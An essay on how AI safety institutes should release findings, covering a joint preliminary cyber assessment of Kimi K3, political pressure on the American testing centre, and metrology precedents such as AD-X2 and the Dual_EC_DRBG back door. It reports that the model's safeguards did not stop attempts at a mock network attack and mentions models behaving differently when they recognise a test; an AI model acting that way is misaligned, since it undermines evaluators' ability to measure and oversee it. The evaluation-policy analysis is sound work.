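Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, using no more than 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). The two strongest closed models had completed it in six and seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from making any of these attempts.

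The institutes included 95% error bars with the ExploitBench scores, and the gap to the American models is far too wide to be due to chance in a sample of 41 tasks. Kimi K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2 is less certain, because a score of 32% has a margin of error of up to about 15 percentage points if the tasks are a random sample of similar ones. The lead is more credible because both models attempted the same tasks and Kimi K3 also got further in the mock network.

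One success in ten attempts proves that Kimi K3 can complete the attack but gives little information about how often it would. The true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Zero successes in 41 attempts is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

UK AISI and CAISI were open about most of the limits. They called the evaluations preliminary and said that the way the model was hosted had restricted them to a selection of cyber tests. They based their estimate of its overall cyber capability on ExploitBench alone, so they gave that estimate a wider range than their estimates for other models. The mock network had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a deliberate way in.

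They also tested the closed American models with some safeguards off, although the public gets them with the safeguards on. That is the right comparison for measuring what each model can do. But a criminal may get more from a weaker model that helps than from a stronger one that refuses, so a result "significantly below" the American models is not entirely reassuring.

The institutes didn't say who had checked the results or when a definitive assessment would follow. They updated the page on 12 August without listing the changes. The main scores match those in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, a news article in The Decoder apparently written before the update, so the update probably didn't change them. It may have changed one sentence, however. The Decoder reported that only a small group of models could complete the network attack, while the updated assessment describes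 such successes as "no longer exclusive to a small set of models". Either The Decoder misread the original or the institutes rewrote it, and with a one-line change note, readers would know which.

### How others used the result

The Decoder also used the scores to support a theory that the institutes had not tested. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, a practice called distillation. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so Fable's outputs would contain little about hacking. The Decoder suggested this could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks and badly on cyber ones. The theory is plausible, but a model trained without distillation by a company with less computing power or less interest in hacking might show the same pattern.

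The article also contains a small statistical mistake. The institutes explained that 400 points on their capability scale multiply the *odds* of solving a task by ten, but The Decoder wrote that the *probability* goes up tenfold. For a task the model solves half the time, ten times the odds means a success rate of about 91%, while ten times the probability would mean 500%. Institutes could prevent such errors by putting a worked example next to the chart.

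In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former State Department official praised the assessment as proof that the United States and its allies can publish results within days. The former official wants standing joint assessments, then testing standards, and would use test results to help determine which Chinese models American firms may host. Two cyber tests from a model's first week justify testing it further, but they are a weak basis for a trade restriction. The institutes should state which uses a preliminary result can support before others decide for them.

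### The DeepSeek-R1 results

The same former official describes a much less successful case in Just Security. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025. The official writes that the American centre tested it within a week, but that the results then "languish[ed] internally for months" because the Commerce Department's leaders were indecisive. This is one person's recollection, and the official wants more testing of Chinese models, but they were leading AI diplomacy at the State Department at the time.

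Companies and governments had to make decisions about DeepSeek without those results. Microsoft began offering R1 to its customers within days, and Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices in early February. The American centre published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models, including R1, at the end of September.

If the account is right, testing R1 took about as long as testing Kimi K3, and the delay came afterwards, while officials decided what to do with the results. An institute can avoid this by agreeing on the release date before anyone knows the scores, much as metrologists agree on the formula for a reference value before they measure.

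### Is three months too long for comments?

On 24 November 2026, NIST released the initial public draft of SP 2400-801, its guide to evaluating the uplift that people get from AI systems. The public has 90 days to comment, until 22 February 2027. Two weeks earlier, NIST had released a draft on attacks against AI systems and allowed only 39 days for comment (NIST, 2026). NIST also released an AI evaluation framework in August, and ANSI reported that comments were due on 6 October, about two months later.

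It is reasonable to take longer on a subject this difficult. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) covers the methodological problems of uplift studies, in which researchers usually decide at random which volunteers get an AI system's help. Few people have run such a study, and NIST needs to hear from them. Advice on how to randomise volunteers or choose a comparison group will still be useful in February.

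Smaller organisations also need time, for example to agree on a joint text. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined 17 others in a comment on NIST's earlier benchmark guidance, asking for explicit civil rights principles and for benchmarks in areas such as housing and lending. But they submitted it on 31 March, the last day allowed, and the Princeton researchers dated *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* the same day, so a longer deadline may only lead commenters to finish later.

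The comment period is also only part of the wait. The second draft of the misuse guidelines came about six months after the first. At that pace, a second draft of SP 2400-801 would appear in late May 2027. AI models change much faster. According to NIST, Z.ai, another Chinese developer, released GLM-5.3 29 days after Kimi K3 came out.

Three months is therefore about right for the parts of the guide that cover experimental design, since evaluators can use the draft in the meantime if they cite it as a draft. It is too slow for advice that depends on current models, such as how much training volunteers need with an AI agent or how large a computing budget to give the agent. NIST could put that advice in a separate annex with its own version number, as it did with the incident practices, and revise it whenever the models change.

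### What an institute may hold back

Institutes can publish early without publishing everything. The Canadian AI Safety Institute proposes explaining methods but withholding sensitive data, as part of a case for maximum transparency with "selective disclosure" as the exception. As AISI summarises it, evaluators may withhold test data about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards, and what they have learned about jailbreaks, because attackers could use the material.

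France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) advises evaluators with little time or money to first establish what decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. They can then start with light tests to see whether anything deserves a closer look, and should state the limitations clearly in any report. The same questions can help an institute decide when to publish. If no possible result would change what anyone does in the next month, it can wait another month before publishing.

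A more awkward objection is that even a partial result can help an attacker. The Kimi K3 assessment contains no working attack, but a criminal could learn from it that Kimi K3 beats GLM-5.2 and doesn't refuse to help. Results that look harmless individually can also help an attacker when combined. For example, refusal rates broken down by topic would show which topic to try first.

For most findings, the objection that publication helps criminals is weak. Criminals can test a model themselves, while a hospital's IT manager is unlikely to spend a week doing so and benefits more from an official warning. A short delay does protect people when the developer of a closed model can still fix a weakness. Keeping quiet about an open-weight model's weak safeguards achieves much less, because nobody can fix the copies people have already downloaded.

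The objection is strong when the finding contains information that few people know. Suppose specialists discover that a model correctly supplies one obscure step in making a dangerous pathogen. An attacker would learn what to ask, and which model to ask, from a single sentence naming the step and the model. An institute should give such a result to the governments and the company concerned, and tell the public only that it has a serious finding about biology.

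Withholding results can also mislead readers, even if every published number is correct. For example, an institute may give the wrong overall impression if it publishes three reassuring tests and withholds an alarming fourth. It should therefore disclose that it has withheld results and say whether they would change the conclusion.

### A label and a rule for release

An institute could put a short status label at the top of every finding. The example below shows how one might have looked on the Kimi K3 assessment on 23 July. The reviewer, the deadline and the recommended uses are invented.

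| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Preliminary, version 1.0 |
| Model tested | Kimi K3, with the name of the hosting service and the dates of the tests |
| Finding | Well below leading US models on two cyber tests; safeguards did not prevent attacks |
| Suitable for | Deciding whether to speed up security fixes or run more tests |
| Not suitable for | Banning the model, or judging risks outside cybersecurity |
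| Error bars | Cover the choice of tasks; do not cover better prompts or tools |
| Checked by | A member of each institute who did not run the tests |
| Withheld | Details of private test material; nothing that would change the finding |
| Next version | By 31 August, using the downloaded weights |
| Changes | None so far |
| Sharing | Unrestricted |

A label won't settle whether to publish at all. As a rough guide, let *B* be the benefit when people act early on a correct finding, *C* the cost when they act on a wrong one, and *q* the chance that the finding is wrong in a way that matters. Early release is worthwhile if

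(1 − q)B > qC, or equivalently q < B / (B + C)

If a false alarm would do three times as much harm (*C*) as a correct warning would do good (*B*), the institute should publish early only when *q*, the probability that the preliminary finding is wrong, is below 25%. It can estimate *q* by comparing its past preliminary and final scores. The values of *B* and *C* are political judgements, so ministers should set rough ones for each kind of finding before they know which company will be embarrassed.

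An institute could turn this into three standing instructions.

- *Release* a finding within two weeks of the last test if *q* is low enough, a second person has reproduced the main score, someone has read the transcripts for faults and cheating, and the label is complete.
- *Hold* it only because of a suspected fault in the test, a weakness that the developer can still fix, or details that would give attackers real help. After 30 days, publish either the finding or a notice that gives the reason for the delay.
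- *Withdraw* it if an error would change the conclusion, but leave the page up with an explanation. If the error changes only a number, issue a new version and list the change.

Under the second instruction, the public would have learned by about the end of February 2025 that the American centre had finished testing DeepSeek-R1. The public would also learn from the notices about outside interference, such as the June 2026 order that the centre stop publishing. One serious drawback is that announcing that an institute is withholding a biology result about a named model is itself a hint. In those few cases, the institute could publish only the number of results it is withholding, without naming the models.

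## Keeping findings free of political direction

Even an institute with sensible rules for releasing its findings may answer to a minister who wants to suppress one. Ministers can legitimately direct much of an institute's work, because they fund it and voters hold them responsible for it. They can ask for more tests of cyberattacks and fewer of fraud, for example, but if they punish the institute for an unwelcome result, its staff will learn not to report such results. The best-known case of such pressure in metrology involved NIST's predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, and the battery powder AD-X2.

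### The test that cost a director his job

In 1947, Jess Ritchie, a California businessman, began selling AD-X2, a powder that he claimed could double or triple the life of a car battery. Hard crystals of lead sulfate slowly build up inside a car battery until it no longer holds a charge. A chemist at the bureau found that AD-X2 contained only sodium sulfate and magnesium sulfate. According to Distillations, Ritchie's own tests had shown that an earlier powder with the same ingredients was useless.

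The bureau had condemned such powders since 1925 and didn't want to test another, but more than 20 senators eventually took an interest. Staff included AD-X2 in a test of another additive and found no effect. They tested it again for the Federal Trade Commission in 1950, with the same result. By early 1952 several agencies and a congressional committee wanted more tests.

Allen Astin, who had recently taken charge of the bureau, then let Ritchie choose the procedure. APS News' *In AD-X2 Controversy, Allen Astin and APS Defend Federal Science* (2024) describes the test of May 1952, which Astin supervised in person. Staff treated some batteries with the powder and left others untreated. Astin later testified that even Ritchie couldn't tell the two groups apart.

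Ritchie complained that the bureau had departed from the agreed procedure, and he obtained a rival test from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Harold Weber, a chemical engineer there, used much weaker acid than a real battery contains. The treated batteries stayed cooler while charging, a difference that Weber thought probably didn't matter. APS News calls the outcome inconclusive, while Schooley, in *Allen V. Astin*, writes that the MIT testers reported that the powder revived certain batteries, and that an MIT spokesman later denied this before Congress. Ritchie's supporters presented the test as a victory, and the bureau needed time to work out what was wrong with it. An AI company that dislikes a result could also commission a test under odd conditions, so an institute should be ready to explain which conditions matter.

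In January 1953 Sinclair Weeks became Commerce Secretary in an administration that had promised to help small businesses. In February the Post Office relied on the bureau's tests to issue a fraud order, which stopped Ritchie's company from doing business by mail. Weeks got the order suspended, and on 24 March he and a deputy asked Astin to resign.

Weeks had some grounds for complaint. A federal laboratory had condemned a small company's product before it existed, had at first refused to test it, and had then supplied the evidence for an order that could have closed the company. Customers kept buying the powder, and Weeks said that the bureau had ignored "the play of the market place". He also believed that a new Secretary could choose the heads of his agencies. But he had a personal connection to the product as well. According to *Political currents* (Martin, 2025), he had chaired the board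 of a company that used AD-X2 and liked it.

The bureau's scientists could explain why customers were satisfied. Ritchie's instructions told customers to clean the battery's terminals, top up the fluid and charge it slowly, all of which can help a weak battery without any powder. Testers can remove this effect by giving untreated batteries the same care. At Senate hearings in June, however, Astin refused to speculate about the customers' satisfaction. The chairman, Edward Thye, trusted mechanics who had used the powder on the job over scientists who had tested it in a laboratory. Astin replied that a laboratory test was more practical because it let testers control the conditions and make more accurate comparisons. Thye's committee left the question open in its final report.

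### What saved Astin

News of the dismissal broke on 31 March. Physicists, chemists and engineers protested through their professional societies, and the journalist Drew Pearson attacked the decision in a column that ran in about 300 newspapers. Nearly 400 of the bureau's staff threatened to leave, which would have disrupted military research. The bureau's visiting committee, an outside body Congress had set up to oversee it, demanded Astin's reinstatement. According to Distillations, President Eisenhower told Weeks to back down. On 17 April, Weeks let Astin stay while the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the bureau's work.

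The academy's reports came out in October and upheld both the tests and the bureau's conduct. Martin and APS News place Weeks's final decision to keep Astin around then, but Schooley dates it to 21 August. If Schooley is right, Weeks gave way about two months before the academy published its verdict on the powder.

Without the bureau's records of repeated tests, the academy could not have cleared it, and its allies would have had little to defend. But the records did not persuade Weeks or Thye. The law helped even less, since Astin resigned as soon as Weeks asked him to and the visiting committee could only advise. Allies outside the government and staff whom the military needed did most to save him.

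Such allies are hard to count on. Martin reports that the visiting committee had doubts about Astin and at first considered using the affair to replace him. Astin's predecessor, Edward Condon, had resigned in 1951 under attack from a congressional committee that suspected him of disloyalty, and no comparable campaign restored him. Astin was a reserved man and a registered Republican, which made him easier to defend.

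The victory was also incomplete. The Post Office cancelled the fraud order because it couldn't prove that Ritchie meant to deceive anyone, and cited the Senate committee's view that the powder might work. Sales of AD-X2 still collapsed over the next few years.

An AI safety institute would find it harder to defend itself this way. The American centre has less than a third of AISI's staff, according to Transformer, so it couldn't threaten the government with hundreds of resignations. Its most obvious allies are the companies whose models it tests. OpenAI has publicly called for a stronger centre, but a company may withdraw its support after a damaging report on its own model.

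### Numbers from the NSA

The press reported Astin's dismissal within a week, but outsiders can influence a standard while staff are still writing it without anyone noticing for years.

In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods of producing random numbers for cryptography. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, had designed one of them, called Dual_EC_DRBG. The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve whose points can be added together and so multiplied by whole numbers. Calculating *s*P from *s* and P is easy, but recovering *s* from the answer is practically impossible. The generator keeps a secret number *s*, called its state, and at each step calculates

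output = x-coordinate of *s*Q, with 16 bits removed

next state = x-coordinate of *s*P

Suppose someone knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q. That person sees one output, tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, and recovers the point *s*Q. Multiplying by *d* gives

*d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P

The x-coordinate of that point is the next state, which lets the eavesdropper predict every later output. Anyone who chose Q by starting from P could easily know *d*, but nobody else could work it out.

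In 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, had asked a fellow drafter where Q came from. The drafter replied that Q was in effect the public half of a random secret key, and that the NSA had blocked a more transparent way of generating it. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly showed how the back door would work, without claiming that the NSA had used it, but NIST left the method in the standard.

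In September 2013, newspapers published documents leaked by Edward Snowden that pointed to a deliberate weakness in the generator. Within days, NIST told people to stop using it, and in April 2014 NIST removed it from a draft revision of the standard. NIST's visiting committee, the successor to the one that had defended Astin, asked seven outside experts to investigate. One of them, the cryptographer Ron Rivest, thought it highly likely that the NSA had designed the generator to leak users' keys to itself.

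In its July 2014 report, the committee found that NIST depended too much on the NSA and had too few cryptographers of its own. It recommended that NIST hire more, work more openly with outside experts, and reconsider the legal requirement to consult the NSA. NIST could still ask the NSA for advice, but it had to be able to judge that advice and, if necessary, reject it. The committee treated independence as partly a matter of expertise, since an institute can't safely overrule an agency whose work it doesn't understand.

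A standard NIST adopted in 2000 also contained unexplained numbers. Its elliptic curves have the form y² = x³ − 3x + b, and the NSA had produced each *b* by putting a long number, called a seed, through a one-way function. Anyone could check the calculation, but the NSA didn't explain where the seeds came from. Critics pointed out that if the agency knew of a secret weakness affecting one curve in a million, it could have found a weak curve by trying about a million seeds.

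On 16 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that one of its AI models had worked out in less than half an hour how the NIST elliptic curve seeds were made. They came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock, which makes a back door much less plausible. People had searched for years for a joke phrase because an NSA employee recalled that the seeds came from one. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had announced a reward for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result and confirmed it in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026).

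Dual_EC_DRBG very probably deserved suspicion and the curves very probably didn't, but for years outsiders could not tell, because NIST had not published the origin of either. Partly for this reason, some developers moved to other curves. Curve25519 was a popular choice, and its designer had published the rules that determined its constants. A short public note from the NSA on how it had generated the seeds would have avoided much of the trouble.

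An AI institute may likewise get test questions or danger thresholds from a security agency. It should record who supplied each one and how they chose it. If the record is secret, the institute can seal it and publish a checksum.

### The American centre's year

In April 2026 Collin Burns became director of the American centre, a post he held for four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. But the Commerce Department said it had picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still going through the hiring formalities, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). A former employee of a company may well have a conflict of interest when testing its models, but the usual remedy is to keep that person off those tests.

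On 5 May, Fall called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Later that month, the Commerce Department took down its page about the centre's new agreements with companies and did not say why.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), the order directs the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA to create a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of advanced models, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Under the order, the NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

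A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause publication of its model assessments while the government carried out the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials behind the instruction. Some people in the administration thought the executive order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. A White House spokeswoman spoke only of a "whole-of-government effort".

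Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. He asked them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible", partly because its reports had warned American businesses about weaknesses in Chinese models. In a letter on 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to justify the removal of the directors, the missing web page and the blocked reports, and requested answers by 1 September (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

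By then Fall had also left, having resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a Commerce official said that Fall's appointment was always temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. The centre still had no permanent director in November.

The centre's reporting line was also changing. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report of 12 October that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A Commerce official said that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run the centre, which would mean they had a role in it before the publication halt. On 8 November ABC News reported that two former officials described the White House arrangement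 as informal and recent.

### What the halt did and didn't stop

The centre has published at least five things since June, so ABC News was too sweeping when it also reported that the centre had "stopped publishing its research".

| Date in 2026 | Publication | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model | Model assessment |
| 23 July | Preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, with AISI | Model assessment |
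| 17 September | Assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities | Model assessment |
| October | Practices for handling incidents, with the NSA and CISA | Methods guidance |
| 24 November | Draft guide to uplift studies | Methods guidance |

The September date comes from *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic report that cites the centre's findings.

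Guidance on methods rarely embarrasses a company or a government, so officials have less reason to block it. The centre could therefore keep publishing guidance while telling readers nothing about the models themselves, and a count of its publications would be a poor measure of its independence.

All three model assessments since June concern Chinese models. NIST's list of the centre's work includes no assessment devoted to an American model since a joint test with AISI during the Biden administration. The centre had therefore concentrated its public assessments on Chinese models well before the reported order.

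A security official could defend this pattern by arguing that a warning is the only remedy for the Chinese models, which are open-weight, while a public report on a closed American model might tell foreign spies which one to steal. But the pattern would look the same if the administration wanted to embarrass Chinese companies and spare American ones. The administration could remove most of the doubt by publishing the rule it follows. Keeping silent invites the sort of suspicion that the elliptic-curve seeds attracted.

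Officials can also suppress part of a report. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told the centre to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and to publish its evaluations "as appropriate". Khanna's letter cites press reports that the latest assessments no longer include such findings. Staff may have dropped the subject to save time, since the Kimi K3 assessment covered only cyber tests. An institute could prevent this uncertainty by publishing a standard list of topics and marking each one in every report as tested, not tested or withheld.

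### Secrecy and access to the president

The strongest reason to classify some results is that government testers have knowledge that outsiders lack. The NSA can build more realistic tests using attack methods and software flaws that it can't reveal, but a detailed report might expose those methods and flaws. The Journal reported that officials also worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. In his letter, Budd accepted much of this argument and praised the NSA's expertise, but he still asked for publication where possible.

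The main drawback of classifying the tests is that fewer people can find mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a proposal to address this. The Defense Department would choose federally funded research centres (independent organisations that work for the government under long-term contracts) to assess the standards used in the tests. NIST would publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who take part in the programme. People with security clearances could then check the tests without revealing them to an attacker.

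The administration has also been secretive about its rules for testing. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office declined to hand over key documents about the voluntary framework. The office had reached an agreement in September with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for the documents. The case for secrecy is much weaker for a document that explains who runs the tests and how companies join than for a classified test question, which can lose its value once it becomes public.

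The case for moving the centre closer to the president is mostly about influence, since an independent report is of limited use if no decision-maker reads it. Transformer reports that the centre played only a small part when the administration blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6, even though the centre's staff appear to have tested at least one of the blocked models days earlier. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to the decisions. Supporters quoted by ABC News hope a move would bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

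AISI already has that kind of access, because its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. But advising a leader is different from having the leader's staff decide what the institute publishes. In the United States, the officials who would supervise the centre's senior staff include Cairncross, who reportedly helped to stop the assessments. The White House could get the advice it wants by inviting the centre's director to its meetings, while leaving decisions about publication with NIST.

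The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that cuts to agencies and openness to outside interests have undermined trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI. On that view, bringing the government's AI centre closer to the White House would make its results harder to trust, even if nobody altered them.

### Who could overrule AISI?

AISI has published unflattering results about American models, but no law gives it a right to publish them. It is a directorate of a ministry and has no statute of its own, so a minister can rename it, change its mission or close it without a vote in Parliament. A code with a basis in law requires its civil servants to give ministers honest and impartial advice, but doesn't entitle them to publish it.

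Metrology institutes are usually more legally independent of ministers than AI safety institutes are. NPL is a company with its own board, and LNE is a public body with a separate legal identity. German federal law gives PTB the task of maintaining the country's units of measurement. NIST sits inside the Commerce Department, but Congress has set out its functions in law and established the visiting committee. Even so, the British government owns NPL and could replace its board, and the Commerce Secretary can put pressure on NIST.

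Metrology institutes also face less temptation to please ministers. A calibration certificate for a one-kilogram weight rarely embarrasses the government, and the next comparison with foreign institutes might expose a falsified one. AISI's findings can damage a company that the government hopes will invest in Britain, and there may be no other institute with the access to check them. AISI therefore probably needs more legal protection than NPL, although it has less.

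Britain has a useful precedent in the Government Chemist, whose duties include refereeing when laboratories disagree about whether food breaks the law. Parliament gave the office its functions by statute, and LGC, a private company, hosts it. A similar statute could make AISI's director responsible for deciding whether a finding is ready to publish, while ministers would still decide how to respond.

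### Four protections and their limits

A fixed term for the director would make a dismissal more conspicuous, but it may not prevent one. The head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics serves a four-year term. In August 2025, about a year and a half into Erika McEntarfer's term, President Trump dismissed her hours after the bureau reported weak employment figures. The next month's figures still came out on schedule and were weak again. The publication calendar and the staff who followed it protected the findings more than the director's term did. A government can also avoid a fixed term by leaving the post to an acting director.

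A legal duty to publish protects the finding more directly, and NIST already works under one. When it investigates a building failure, such as the Surfside collapse, the law requires it to publish a report within 90 days of finishing. The law also requires NIST's director to withhold information that might endanger the public, so the exception rests with the head of a scientific agency. Congress could apply the same rule to AI assessments. Officials can still delay a report by never declaring the work complete, so the centre should list each test publicly when it begins, or give the list to Congress in confidence if the model is still secret.

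The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill that a House committee considered in June 2026, would write the centre into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Transformer reports that this could protect the centre from a hostile administration and help it recruit. But Congress had also written the Bureau of Standards into law, and Weeks still dismissed Astin. The bill would protect findings much better if it set a deadline for publishing them. It also calls for a study of moving the centre out of NIST. The move might distance the centre from the department's commercial goals, but the centre would lose the visiting committee and the benefit of NIST's reputation.

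Outside boards have helped NIST twice, both times after the damage was done. The visiting committee defended Astin only after he had lost his job, and its experts examined Dual_EC_DRBG eight years after NIST adopted it. A board for an AI institute should be able to see unpublished results during the year and report to the legislature without the minister's approval. Its members should come from several fields and serve staggered terms, so that one minister can't replace them all at once. Some would need security clearances, which the government could deny to exclude a critic.

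Joint publication with another country is the quickest protection to arrange. If the American centre and AISI have tested a model together, and each has the right to publish if the other withdraws, an official in Washington can't suppress the result alone. The two have already published together on Kimi K3, but that was a Chinese model, and neither government had much reason to protect its maker. An agreement covering American models would be a harder test, because the American government might respond by sharing less. It showed in September that it could persuade companies to keep their models from AISI.

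The two institutes could begin with models that are already on sale, since AISI can test those without special access. Before testing, they should agree on a release date for the report and on which details to withhold. If one government then wanted to stop the report, it would have to ask the other to break a published commitment.

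## Checking the institute's own work and correcting its errors

An institute that can publish without a minister's permission can also disclose its own mistakes. Metrology institutes let outsiders inspect how they work, and they can publicly lose recognition for a service they perform badly.

### Quality systems and visits from peers

Apart from its rules on impartiality, the laboratory standard ISO/IEC 17025 mostly covers routine procedures. It requires a laboratory to write down its methods, keep records that would let someone else repeat a measurement, authorise particular people to do each job, and audit itself. These arrangements make up the laboratory's *quality system*.

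The standard also covers work that breaks the laboratory's own rules. The laboratory has to decide whether to halt the work and withhold reports, judge how serious the fault is, and check whether it affected earlier results. If necessary, it tells customers and recalls what it sent them. It must also settle in advance who can authorise a restart, so that the decision need not be left to the team that most wants to resume.

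Under the CIPM MRA, an institute can have an accreditation body assess its quality system, as NPL does, or it can declare that it meets the standard and let other institutes check, as PTB does. In the second case, specialists in a field such as temperature visit for a few days, watch the staff measure and read the records. They know where people cut corners because they do the same job at their own institutes, but they may go easy on a host who will one day inspect them.

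Each claimed capability also gets its own review. The institute states what it can measure, over what range and with what uncertainty. Experts from its own region, and then from other regions, can challenge the claim before the BIPM publishes it.

### Losing a capability and getting it back

Suppose an institute claims to measure water flow to within 0.03%. A comparison puts its result 0.05% away from a reference value that has an uncertainty of 0.01%. If the institute's result did not contribute to the reference value, its normalised error is

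0.05 / √(0.03² + 0.01²) ≈ 1.6

The limit is 1, so the comparison contradicts the claim. The institute can find and fix the fault, or it can declare a larger uncertainty, which here would have to be about 0.05%. If it does neither, the capability can be suspended, which metrologists call "greying out". The entry disappears from the list of recognised capabilities, and the institute can't issue certificates for that service under the arrangement. To restore the entry, the institute has to explain what went wrong, show that it has fixed the problem, and usually measure again alongside another institute.

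A comparison sometimes lets an institute pass too easily. Frahm and Wright (2022), in *Evaluating Inter-laboratory Comparison Data*, point out that the normalised error falls as the uncertainty grows, whatever the reason for the uncertainty. In one comparison, the flow meter that travelled between laboratories drifted by up to 0.23% in three years, yet two laboratories passed with claimed uncertainties of 0.03% or less. Frahm and Wright also recalculated another participant's results with twice the scatter in its readings, and its normalised error improved from 1.03 to 0.79.

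They recommend a third verdict, "inconclusive", for when the sample and the scatter of the readings together contribute more than twice as much uncertainty as the laboratory's own standard. AI safety institutes would need such a rule more than flow laboratories do, because an agent's score can vary widely from run to run. Without the rule, an institute with erratic results could be judged to agree with every other institute.

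An error in NIST's standard for radium-223 reached clinical use before NIST corrected it. Doctors inject this radioactive isotope to treat prostate cancer that has spread to the bones, and they rely on the standard to measure the dose. The old standard made every dose look weaker than it was. In 2015 Brian Zimmerman and colleagues at NIST reported new measurements that differed from it by 9.5%, far more than the standard's stated uncertainty.

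NIST reviewed its 2008 data and issued a new standard. The maker of the radium drug then raised the dose on the label from 50 to 55 kilobecquerels per kilogram of body weight, so that patients would keep getting the same amount of radium as in the clinical trials. Hospitals had to adjust their instruments to match. The treatment had been consistent all along because everyone had used the same wrong standard. An error in a benchmark score does not cancel out in this way if a government has set its danger threshold by some other means.

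### Staff who know it is a test

Staff know about peer visits and comparisons, which weakens both as checks. Researchers in medical testing have measured how much difference this knowledge makes.

*Crisis in Drug Testing* (Hansen, Caudill and Boone, 1985) describes how the US Centers for Disease Control tested 13 laboratories that analyzed urine for 262 methadone clinics. The researchers arranged for prepared samples to be sent in as if they came from patients. The share of drug-containing samples that were analyzed incorrectly varied greatly from one laboratory to another.

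| Drug in the sample | Best laboratory's error rate | Worst laboratory's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Barbiturates | 11% | 94% |
| Amphetamines | 19% | 100% |
| Cocaine | 0% | 100% |
| Morphine | 5% | 100% |

Some laboratories also reported drugs that weren't in the samples, with error rates of up to 37% for amphetamines. The same laboratories did better on samples they knew were tests. Hansen and colleagues concluded that staff took more care with those.

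A later study, *Evaluation of Mycology Laboratory Proficiency Testing* (Reilly, Salkin and colleagues, 1999), compared 12 years of declared tests in identifying fungi at 188 laboratories in New York State with routine identifications by 88 of them from patients' specimens. Error rates were similar for *Candida albicans*, the most common species, but significantly higher in routine work for several others. Extra care on the declared tests may not explain the whole difference, because those tests were also easier, using ideal specimens grown in good conditions.

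The Houston Forensic Science Center has disguised tests well enough that its analysts rarely recognize them. Between 2015 and 2018 its quality staff sent 973 fake cases through the laboratory. Analysts completed 901 of them and spotted only 51 as fakes.

AI evaluators already worry that models behave differently when they recognise a test. The drug-testing results suggest that they should also worry about evaluation teams behaving differently when they know they are being tested. A team running a comparison for the Network will probably read every transcript and check every setting, but it may not do so when testing its fourth model of the month.

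### Plutonium and a loose fuel element

Some metrology institutes also handle dangerous things, and NIST has had two serious accidents with nuclear material.

On 9 June 2008, a glass vial cracked while a guest researcher was working with it at NIST's laboratory in Boulder, Colorado. The vial held about a quarter of a gram of plutonium powder, a certified reference material that NIST had bought to help develop radiation detectors. The researcher washed some of the plutonium down a sink and carried traces into other rooms before anyone understood what had happened. Doctors found small amounts in a few people's bodies but did not expect anyone to fall ill.

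NIST investigated and brought in outside experts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had licensed the material, ran its own inspection, and the Commerce Secretary set up a commission on safety at NIST. The investigators found that the researcher had not been trained to handle plutonium and that managers had let the work begin without properly assessing the hazards. NIST stopped plutonium work in Boulder and did not restart it.

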